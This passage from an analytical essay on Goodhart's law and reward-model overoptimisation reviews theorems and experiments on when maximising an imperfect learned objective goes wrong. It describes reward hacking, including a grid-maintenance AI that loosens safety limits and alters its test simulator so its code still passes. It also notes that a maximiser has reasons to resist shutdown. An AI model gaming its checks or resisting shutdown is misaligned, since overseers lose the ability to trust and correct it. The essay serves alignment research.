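The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher U than c, and the other steps hold because no error is larger than e. Regret is therefore at most 2e, however hard the machine searches. The argument also covers policies with uncertain results, because the average of errors no larger than e is also no larger than e.

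At the railway junction, the four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. If every learned score is within 0.05 of the true one, a machine that maximises the learned score can lose at most 0.1. The second-best setting is 0.2 worse than the best, so the machine has to choose the best. It would choose the setting worth 0, which crashes the trains, only if some score was wrong by at least 0.45.

The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so an error is small only relative to the differences in V between the available outcomes. Safety doesn't strictly require U to be close to V everywhere, since adding 100 to every score makes U wrong everywhere without changing any decision.

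One might expect errors to pile up in a machine that collects rewards over a long time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that receives between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the weight of each later step by a discount factor g. The most it can collect is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − g). If the learned reward is within e of the true one after every possible history, it misjudges the total for any policy by at most e / (1 − g), so the agent loses at most

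2e / (1 − g)

With e = 0.01 and g = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. Errors and rewards both accumulate, so the loss stays at or below 2% of the maximum total reward.

Tětek and colleagues prove that no smaller limit holds in general. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between actions worth 0.51 and 0.49, and the learned reward puts both at 0.50. If the agent always picks the worse action, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total. Random errors do less damage but don't cancel out. In one world that Tětek and colleagues construct, each score is too high or too low by e at random. A quarter of the time, the errors make the worse of two actions look as good as the better one, so the agent loses a quarter of the limit on average.

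These limits assume that the agent finds the best policy by its own standards. An agent that falls slightly short and can rewrite its own policy may do much worse in the long run. Because it discounts the future, a rewrite that ruins its behaviour from step 500 onwards counts as only a small loss when judged from step 1. If it starts within 0.01 of the best policy and g is 0.99, the most it can lose from a later step onwards grows by about 1% per step, and after roughly 900 steps it can lose everything. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to reach it. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants to weaken the maximiser, because in their model small lapses in maximising can compound, whereas a small error in U doesn't.

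### Approximation and generalisation

In the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations*, John Wentworth drew a general lesson from the 2e argument: "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation." A rough U is safe to maximise if it is roughly right everywhere, but a proxy that fails under optimisation has usually tracked the goal well in one region and is not even roughly right outside it.

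Wentworth hopes to find definitions that stay right under any amount of optimisation pressure, and uses secure electronics as an example. Engineers want a device's radio emissions to reveal nothing about the signals inside it. Even if the emissions and signals are uncorrelated, an eavesdropper may find a subtler pattern. But if their mutual information is zero, the emissions carry no information about the signals, so even the most ingenious eavesdropper can't learn anything about the signals from them.

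A critic replied that nobody can confirm this from a finite sample. Two fair coins, each flipped three times, may both come up heads, heads, tails and so appear connected when they are not. A physical device may also match the engineers' model in every test and depart from it later. Another participant answered that engineers always work to a tolerance, and that a thick enough lead wall will reduce the leak to an acceptable level.

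Both seem right, and their points also apply to U. The 2e argument requires only a tolerance, but that tolerance has to hold for untested outcomes. Engineers can use physics to predict how a lead wall will behave in untested cases, but nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks.

Closeness everywhere is also a poor description of the proxies people use at present. Laidlaw and colleagues considered defining a good proxy as one that never differs from the true reward by more than a fixed amount, but rejected this because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two differ enormously in some situations. They also rejected a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, who required that raising the proxy never lower the true reward and found that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies. The 2e argument is less strict than that definition because it allows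 the true reward to fall slightly when the proxy rises.

### One wrong score

Training normally provides a weaker assurance. Developers sample some cases, measure how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and adjust the network until the average error is low. The network can still badly overrate a single outcome, and a maximiser will pursue that outcome if the network rates it above all the others.

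Cross and colleagues work out how strict such a test must be. In their finite version, the world has a fixed number of possible states, every score lies between 0 and 1, and U passes if it differs from V on no more than a chosen share of the states. They call U catastrophic if every optimiser of U, whatever its starting point, drives V towards its lowest value as the optimiser grows more powerful. If people regard no state as perfect, so that V never reaches 1, a catastrophic U can pass any test that allows even one error. To prove this, they copy V and change the score of the worst state to 1. Ten two-way railway switches have 1,024 settings, so a U that is wrong about only one setting is right about more than 99.9% of them and can still make a maximiser choose the worst.

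People are better protected when they consider more settings perfect. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 settings are perfect and V takes at least three different values. A catastrophic U must then contain 51 errors, about 5% of the settings, because it has to underrate all 50 perfect settings and overrate the worst one. But this protection depends on scores being capped at 1, so that overrating the worst setting can only tie it with a perfect one. If scores had no upper limit, a single error could put the worst setting above all 50.

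The continuous version is worse, because a catastrophic U can pass the test no matter how strict it is. The world is now a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box.

To see how such a U passes the test, suppose there is a single coordinate, sampled uniformly, and U may differ from V by more than 0.05 at no more than one point in a thousand. U copies V, except that it replaces values below 0.025 with 0.025 and values above 0.975 with 0.975. At the point where V is lowest, U also has a narrow spike that rises to 1. It has a similar spike down to 0 somewhere else, because the theorem requires U to use the whole scale. Each spike extends 0.0002 to either side, so together they cover 0.0008 of the line, and a random test lands on one less than once in a thousand tries. Everywhere else, U is within 0.025 of V. U reaches 1 only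 at the tip of the upward spike, so a policy that maximises U chooses the point where V is lowest.

When the world has many coordinates, random tests can miss an overrated region even if it is wide in every coordinate. With 100 coordinates, a region that spans 90% of the range of each fills only about 1 part in 38,000 of the space. Knowing the worst state doesn't help much either. If the testers always checked that state, U would have to be roughly right there, but Cross and colleagues note that some utility functions that pass the tests would still lead to a state almost as bad.

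All of these are proofs that such functions exist, and they don't show that training produces them.

### Whether training leaves spikes

Image classifiers provide some evidence about what training produces. Developers train a network by calculating how to adjust it so that it classifies pictures correctly, and an attacker can use the same calculation to alter a picture so that the network misclassifies it. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network confidently wrong. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

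The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that is similar to the situation Cross and colleagues constructed. A network had to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random samples. But its learned boundary was wrong in most directions and cut through the spheres, so it misclassified some points on them. Making no errors on 10 million samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a search through a billion candidates could come across about 300 errors.

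In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would remove such errors from competitive networks before people were trying to build human-level AI from those networks. Yudkowsky thought that more computing power would not be enough, and that a powerful intelligence would find whatever errors remained. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. But Christiano also guessed that adversarial training, which repeatedly finds such pictures and trains the network on them, would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

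The essay leans towards Christiano's view. Madry and colleagues had already trained a network that reads handwritten digits in this way. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that a person would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. Gaziv and colleagues later trained networks on photographs in the same way, and found that the networks' remaining errors had come to resemble human ones. Pictures altered to fool the networks also changed what people saw in brief viewings, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

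This is real progress, but a reader of the essay pointed out that pictures make adversarial training much easier. The designers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a bird still shows a bird, so they know the right answer for every attack they allow. A machine choosing among possible futures isn't limited to slight alterations of familiar ones, and only people could judge how good a strange future would be. Asking them about millions of futures would be slow, and Gaziv and colleagues' result suggests that the right search could also find futures that people would misjudge.

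### Four ways a proxy fails

Spikes are one of several ways that maximising a learned utility function can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which differ in how much damage they do and in what might prevent it.

The mildest is regressional Goodhart. Whenever a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest score selects for favourable noise as well as for the goal. No choice of proxy avoids this unless the proxy is exact. Suppose a machine compares a million plans whose true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U is the sum of the two. The calculation gives these averages for the plan with the highest U:

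| Plans compared | Winner's learned score (U) | Winner's true value (V) | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The highest-scoring of a million plans scores about 6.9 on U, but its actual value is only about 3.4. A random plan would have been worth 0 on average, though, and each wider search still finds a better plan than the last. U is a poor guide, because its typical error is as large as the typical difference in value between plans, but maximising it still achieves about 70% of the value of the best plan available.

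*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because the machine can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In this example, it should expect a plan to be worth half its score. Halving every score doesn't change which plan wins, but the correction can change it if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one plan scores 6 with the same noise as before, and another scores 5 with errors half as large. The best estimates of their true values are 3 and 4, so a machine that makes the correction chooses the second plan.

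The result depends heavily on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that which one occurs depends on how common very large errors are. But if errors are independent of V, the winner is never worse on average than a plan picked at random. Doing worse than that requires errors that favour bad plans, like the spike on the worst state.

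Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the learner's model was too simple. A straight line may fit a curve well over the observed range, where the bend is slight, but be badly wrong far outside it. In other cases the world behaves differently in the new region. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere, and a wind gauge may read too low in storms stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because it appears suddenly when a system grows more powerful. Bayes' rule helps only if the machine already assigns some probability to the relationship breaking down.

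In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its connection to the goal. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest will slow the wind, even if the original measurements were perfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with language models. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

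In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. With AI, the adversary could be the policy that the proxy is supposed to judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and warns that the trends it measured might not hold for models that could.

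Regressional errors can stay within a small e, and then the 2e limit applies. Extremal, causal and adversarial failures produce outcomes on which U and V differ greatly, so a test on ordinary outcomes can miss them completely.

### How searching harder uses up average accuracy

A reward model's average error applies only to the kind of response it was measured on. A maximiser changes which responses appear, moving the system away from the data on which the reward model's scores were accurate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how quickly this happens in best-of-N sampling, which selects the response with the highest reward-model score out of N.

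Let s be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the responses the policy ordinarily writes. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the delivered responses is at most N × s², and their typical error is at most √N × s. If s is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is at most 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 the bound is 1, which is the whole scale, so the reward model's average accuracy no longer guarantees anything about the delivered responses.

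Whether the damage occurs depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose reward model A overrates one response in 100 by 0.1, reward model B overrates one in 10,000 by 1, and both are otherwise correct, so both have s = 0.01. Suppose also that all correctly scored responses are equally good, and that an overrated response is worse than them by about as much as it is overrated but narrowly wins whenever it is among the N.

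| Responses compared (N) | Average loss with A | Average loss with B | Limit from average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1 |

Developers who compared the two at N = 100 would prefer B, but B would be a much worse choice at N = 10,000. They can't use a trial with a light search to predict how well a reward model will perform under a heavier search.

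Huang and colleagues prove that, for every N, some reward model does as much damage as the limit allows, apart from minor factors. They also prove that no other way of using the scores avoids the problem entirely. How well any method can do depends on coverage, which is how often the original model already produces the responses that people would want. Suppose the ideal policy always gives a response that the original model gives once in 10,000 tries. For any method of choosing responses, there is then some true reward, compatible with s = 0.01, on which the method may fall short of the ideal policy by 0.25 or more. If the original model gives the ideal response once in 100 tries, the figure is only 0.025. Average accuracy is therefore least useful for finding responses that people would almost never have produced themselves, which is where they most want a powerful machine's help.

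Huang and colleagues propose a method that can at least stop the damage from growing with N. It uses the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues also favour, to limit how much weight a rare response can gain from a high score. In a test on mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' method rose and levelled off. Developers still have to choose how strict the limit should be. The best setting depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and developers may not know either of these.

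A machine that acts in the world can move further from its data than one that only selects among its own drafts. Maier and colleagues discuss recommendation systems, whose suggestions gradually change what their users do. The system's data then describes users as they were before it influenced them, and the more influence a system has, the faster its data goes out of date.

Maier and colleagues then argue that severe failure under strong optimisation is plausibly the default, because some error is certain. But the 2e argument shows that error leads to disaster only if U is far from V on an outcome the machine can reach.

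### A guarantee that would settle the matter

The 2e proof assumes more than it needs. It requires only that U not overrate the chosen outcome by more than e and not underrate the best outcome by more than e. Designers could therefore let U underrate other outcomes by any amount. Scoring the train crash at −100, for example, would be a huge error but would do no harm. Designers would only need to show that U doesn't greatly overrate anything the machine can bring about, and that it scores at least one very good outcome roughly correctly. The machine would then achieve a result nearly as good as that outcome. A U that marks down everything unfamiliar might meet both conditions, but the machine would then miss any improvement that looked strange.

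Nobody can test every outcome, so the guarantee has to cover the outcomes between tests. One way is to limit how abruptly the error can change. If U − V changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every reachable outcome is within a distance d of a tested one, the error anywhere exceeds the largest tested error by at most L × d. A low enough limit would rule out the spike in the one-coordinate example, which has a slope of nearly 5,000. But this approach would take far too many tests in a complicated world. Testing 10 values of each coordinate takes 10 billion tests with 10 coordinates, and 10^100 with 100. V also changes abruptly in some places. Flipping one switch at the junction turns an acceptable journey into a crash, so a U that followed V accurately would have to change just as abruptly there. Designers would need to know where these changes in V occur, and they can't learn that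 by testing U more.

Even without a proof, an experiment could show whether the worst error shrinks as networks become more accurate on average. Researchers would choose a setting in which they can compute V exactly, such as a detailed simulation, and train networks of increasing size to learn V from a limited sample. They would then search as hard as they could for outcomes that each network overrates, widening the search as the networks grew, and record the worst overrating found. If it shrank along with the average error, the 2e limit would apply in practice, and further training could reduce e. If the average error kept falling but the worst overrating did not, greater accuracy would only mean that a maximiser had to search longer before finding an outcome that ruins the result.

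## Missing values, wrong trade-offs and the information a safe objective needs

A learned utility function can have systematic errors as well as chance errors at a few points. Designers may leave a whole kind of value out of U, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, or they may include every kind but misjudge how much of one is worth giving up for another. Both errors affect nearly every outcome, and theorists can predict much of how a maximiser will behave as a result.

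### Values left out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people care about. V rises with each attribute, but raising any of them uses resources, and the fixed supply rules out having a lot of everything. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The designers give a robot a proxy U that rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, just as King Midas's wish covered gold but not food. The robot then changes the world step by step until U is as high as possible.

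If this process settles on a final state, every attribute left out of U is at its lowest level there. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little, which would free some resources without changing U, and use those resources to raise an attribute included in U. U would then rise, so the state would not be final. The robot need not be hostile to the omitted attribute, or even represent it.

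Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where value is V = x + y. Producing them uses 2^x + 2^y units of resources, 20 units are available, and neither attribute can fall below 0. Each extra point of happiness uses twice as many units as the one before. The proxy is U = x, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. The world starts with 3 points of each attribute, which uses 16 units and leaves 4 spare.

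| Stage | Happiness (U) | Beauty | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Robot spends the spare budget | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Robot cuts beauty to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Robot cuts beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Robot cuts beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

V rises at first, because the robot is using spare resources for something people want. It falls once the robot has to reduce beauty to increase happiness further, and the last cut removes one point of beauty to add 0.08 points of happiness. The best world possible with the available resources has about 3.32 points each of happiness and beauty, with a V of 6.64.

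Beauty stops falling here only because it has reached its minimum. If the minimum were −100, the robot would lower beauty to −100, and V would be about −96 because happiness still could not exceed 4.33. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which this can happen with any proxy that ignores something. For every level of V, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. If the condition holds and an ignored attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually lowers V below any given level.

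Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each extra unit of budget that goes to the same attribute then adds less value. Without them, leaving an attribute out of the objective can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and V = x + 2y. A unit of budget always adds twice as much value when it goes to y instead of x, so a robot that maximises y alone reaches the best possible world.

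Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can fall below zero. Suppose the scores start at 2, 4, 5 and 5, so that V, their sum, is 16. A system that maximises the first two could pass through a state where all four scores are 5 and V is 20, but it ends with about 7.1 on each of its two targets and zero on the other two, where V is about 14.1. All four attributes count equally in V and in the limit on attention, so maximising any other pair would also end with V at about 14.1.

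### Whether people end up worse off than today

A theorem that depends on how far an attribute could fall does not show that people will lose anything. Neth makes this objection with the same example. If the world starts with 2 points each of happiness and beauty, V starts at 4 and ends at 4.25 after the robot acts. People are better off than before, even though the compactness condition holds.

The condition is also too strict because it excludes every V that has a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those too. For example, if V is an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1, the balanced world is still the best one and the robot still abandons beauty, but the theorem no longer applies.

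Neth replaces compactness with two conditions about balance. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible world, at least one attribute the proxy ignores is above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't produce a best world. Actual Balance requires that some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Starting at 3 and 3 meets this condition because no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting at 2 and 2 doesn't.

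Actual Balance is easier to assess than compactness, because it requires only a ranking of worlds, without numerical values. Someone who would reject any future without novelty, however rich it was in other ways, already accepts that Actual Balance holds for a machine that ignores novelty. We can't tell from the condition how soon the loss will come, because Neth's results, like the theorem they revise, are about the final state of the optimisation.

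Neth also measures the loss from maximising the proxy against both the best world and the starting one. In the example that starts at 3 and 3, the losses are 2.4 and 1.75 points respectively. The larger figure is the most that people should give up to find out V and maximise it instead.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a human can look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off.

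This guarantees nothing if the robot may behave in any way that raises U, because it could wreck an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in another. In that case, the safest choice is to switch the robot off at once. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices an ignored attribute only as much as its gains elsewhere require. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it divided by the cost of that increase. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the robot makes only small changes, any gain in U is also a gain in V.

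Suppose the two-attribute world starts with 4 points of happiness and 2 of beauty, which uses the whole budget. The next unit of resources would add four times as much value if it went to beauty rather than happiness, so the human chooses U = y. Each day the robot moves one unit of the budget from happiness to beauty.

| Day | Happiness | Beauty (U) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
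| 6 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 7 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 6.63 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

A human who checks after a week can switch the robot off and keep nearly all of the gain, but by the end of a month the world has no happiness left. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react in time.

With more attributes, this method guarantees improvement only until the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy matters as much as the least sensitive one inside it. The robot can reach the best feasible world only if it also holds every attribute outside the proxy constant and each new proxy includes both the most and the least sensitive attributes. Resources then move from where they matter least to where they matter most.

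Neth doubts that people could follow these instructions. They would have to measure every attribute and know how much V depends on each, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth suggests a less demanding plan of watching whether things are getting worse overall and stopping if they are. This could work for public policy, but the damage may appear late, or something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, may hide the proxy's effect. The machine must also let people switch it off, which a maximiser has reasons not to do.

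Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested regular updating of the proxy reward on small language models. A much larger reward model simulated the human and supplied the true scores. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated responses, the simulated human compared them, and a new proxy learned from the comparisons before training continued. The gap between proxy and true score tended to shrink from round to round. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds regardless of the design.

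Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round helped most. Restarting each round from the original model was also robust, whereas other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Because restoring an earlier model doesn't reverse its effects on the world, updating offers the least protection against damage that people can't undo.

### Every value included, but weighed wrongly

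Neth also criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only "subset proxies", which leave attributes out. A proxy can include every attribute that matters and still combine them wrongly, for instance by adding two attributes with equal weight because nobody knows the right weights.

Cross and colleagues analyse proxies of this kind, assuming that U and V both rise with every attribute and differ only in their trade-offs. A maximiser of such a proxy at least reaches the frontier, the set of feasible combinations in which one attribute can rise only if another falls. But for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind ranks it above all the others, so the worst result is the frontier point that people like least.

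Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant, buying ingredients and preparing meals on a fixed budget. Its designers have trained it to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. At one extreme of this trade-off, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Some proxy that rises with both attributes is highest at that extreme.

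The loss from a wrong weight depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose each attribute runs from 0 to 10, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the owners give them equal weight.

| Weight on meals relative to satisfaction in U | Meals | Satisfaction | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 10 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 10.10 |

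Getting the weight wrong by a factor of three loses only about a tenth of V, because the frontier is curved and the last few meals require giving up a lot of satisfaction. Now suppose the frontier is straight, so that meals and satisfaction add up to at most 10, and the owners value them as √meals + √satisfaction. The best choice is 5 of each, worth 4.47. A machine maximising a proxy that adds the two, with 1% more weight on meals, chooses 10 meals and no satisfaction, worth 3.16. It goes to an extreme because the proxy ignores diminishing returns, and the small error in the weight determines which extreme.

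These failures are milder than the train crash. V rises with both attributes, so even the restaurant's worst frontier point is better than an idle kitchen. For a proxy of this kind to choose the worst state of all, the frontier must include a state that every other state beats on at least one attribute. Cross and colleagues consider such cases possible but not very natural. As with their spikes, the proof shows only that bad proxies exist.

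Language models trained on rubrics show both kinds of error. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a second model checks a response against each one and adds up the points. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that as the total score rose, scores on some of its component qualities systematically fell. They attribute this partly to imbalance, where the policy favours qualities that many criteria cover, and partly to absence, where no criterion covers a quality.

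*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised the rewarded coverage by five points in medical consultations. Appropriateness, which the researchers had held out from training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a stronger grader roughly halved the decline in overall quality, but models still improved on the listed criteria while getting worse on unlisted qualities. These results match the attribute model's pattern but don't confirm its mechanism, because the resource that these qualities compete for is less obvious than a restaurant's budget.

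### How much information a safe objective must carry

Designers may be unable to list everything that matters or weigh it correctly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much they would have to tell a machine to make maximising safe. The bound applies to objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the machine brings them about, as U does in the standard model.

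The definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen score is much more dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that score, and the result will probably be worth almost nothing to people. An outcome is catastrophic if its average V falls below a threshold between these two levels.

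Marklund and colleagues give the example of a utility company that uses an AI to maintain the software that runs an energy grid. The reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

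Their theorem states that U must carry at least this many bits of information about V:

bits ≥ (1 / a) × D(t, b)

D(t, b) = t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b))

Here t is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average V that a capable machine achieves by maximising the best score chosen without any information, plus half the standard deviation. The attainability a is the chance that a capable machine could bring about one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If this average differs between outcomes, a is the highest average.

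D is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because the designers must write U before they know which outcomes the machine will be able to reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, a list of safe outcomes needs about a million entries to be likely to include one the machine can reach.

A simplified version shows why the two factors multiply. In it, someone sorts all outcomes at random into a million groups, and a later draw makes only one group attainable. The machine will choose the outcome U ranks highest in that group. For the machine to do well on average, U has to rank a safe outcome highest in a large share of the groups. Knowing the value of outcomes in one group doesn't help the designers evaluate outcomes in another, so they have to supply the information for each group separately.

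Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits

Multiplying by a million gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is about the size of a novel in plain text. A person's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so designers who relied on comparisons alone would need at least 4 million comparisons, which would be expensive but not impossible to collect.

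Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts because they assume safe outcomes are rarer. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If every outcome has a value of either 1 (safe) or 0 (worthless), and we ignore the small correction for variation, b is the share of outcomes that are safe. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and the attainability at one in a million.

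| Share of outcomes that are safe | D in bits | Minimum information in U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.74 | 92 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.98 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in 10^12 | 18.9 | 2.4 megabytes |
| 1 in 10^100 | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 1 in 2^(16 trillion) | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

D grows only with the logarithm of the rarity of safe outcomes, so even if just one outcome in 10^100 is safe, the bound comes to 21 megabytes. The largest figure requires safe outcomes to be so rare that identifying one takes about as much data as recording everything the machine will observe. Identifying a safe record can take much less data than that, because different records can be equally safe, such as two logs that differ only in an irrelevant line. If a thousand yes-or-no conditions were enough to guarantee safety, about a thousand bits would identify a safe record, however long the record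 was.

Almost every random terabyte of data is noise and describes no world that anybody would want, which supports the authors' argument. But this noise also describes nothing that a machine could bring about, and the baseline concerns what a capable machine would actually produce. The relevant figure is therefore the share of outcomes within its reach that anybody would want. Nobody knows that figure, and someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the fragility of value will think it extremely small.

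### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. This is plainly false of people, who don't judge two nearly identical days at a power station separately. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version for groups of similar outcomes, in which outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the machine can reach at least one outcome in a given group.

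They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If a machine can't reach one member of a group, it probably can't reach the others either, so the group is no more attainable than a single outcome. The result depends heavily on this step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all or none are attainable, the bound stays at 4 million bits. If their chances are independent, the machine can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls to about 6 bits.

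Some natural groups look more like the second case. "The grid keeps running much as it does now" covers hot summers, cold winters and every ordinary pattern of demand. Each such record is unlikely on its own, but the machine can probably reach one of them whatever the weather does. A defender of the theorem can reply that U must also recognise members of the group in conditions its designers never saw, which a learned function may fail to do. That is a fair worry about how well U generalises, but for these groups the theorem doesn't show that U needs an impossible amount of information. A low bound also doesn't prove that a few bits would be enough.

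The objective is also final once the designers have written it. A machine that could ask questions after learning about its environment would need guidance only on the outcomes it could reach. In the simplified version with a million groups, people would have to give guidance on one group instead of a million. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the machine proposes outcomes one at a time for people to accept or reject, it has an even chance of finding a safe one within about 700 proposals. Marklund and colleagues consider continually updating the objective a promising remedy, but leave open when it would work. It requires people who can judge the proposals and a machine that keeps asking. The debate over fully updated deference was about whether a machine would keep asking.

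Finally, the theorem assumes that the machine knows its environment perfectly and can find the best policy for U. No existing system is close to this. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with frozen parameters, and that such a model doesn't explicitly optimise an objective while people use it. They leave the question of whether it might behave as if it did to later work. The result is therefore less relevant to present systems, but this is little reassurance about future ones, because the assumption will become more accurate as machines become more capable.

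### When a poor objective still helps

Even imperfect knowledge can be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designers can supply, some U within that limit, optimised with the right amount of pressure, achieves a higher average V than any policy chosen with no information. The theorem requires only that the best policies available to someone with no information sometimes differ in value.

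To prove it, they build U from a faint copy of V and a large amount of unrelated noise. The machine starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then shifts a little probability towards those that score highly on U. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad policy as a good one, so under light optimisation its effects cancel out on average and the faint copy of V produces a small gain. Heavy optimisation instead selects the policies whose scores the noise raises most.

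A different example shows the whole rise and fall. Suppose half of a machine's plans are worth 0.6 and half are worth 0.4, and U scores them correctly. One more plan, with a starting probability of about one in a million, is worth 0, but U scores it 1. The machine is a Boltzmann optimiser, like the one at the railway junction, with optimisation pressure λ.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the worthless plan | Average V |
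|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 40 | 95% | 0.03 |

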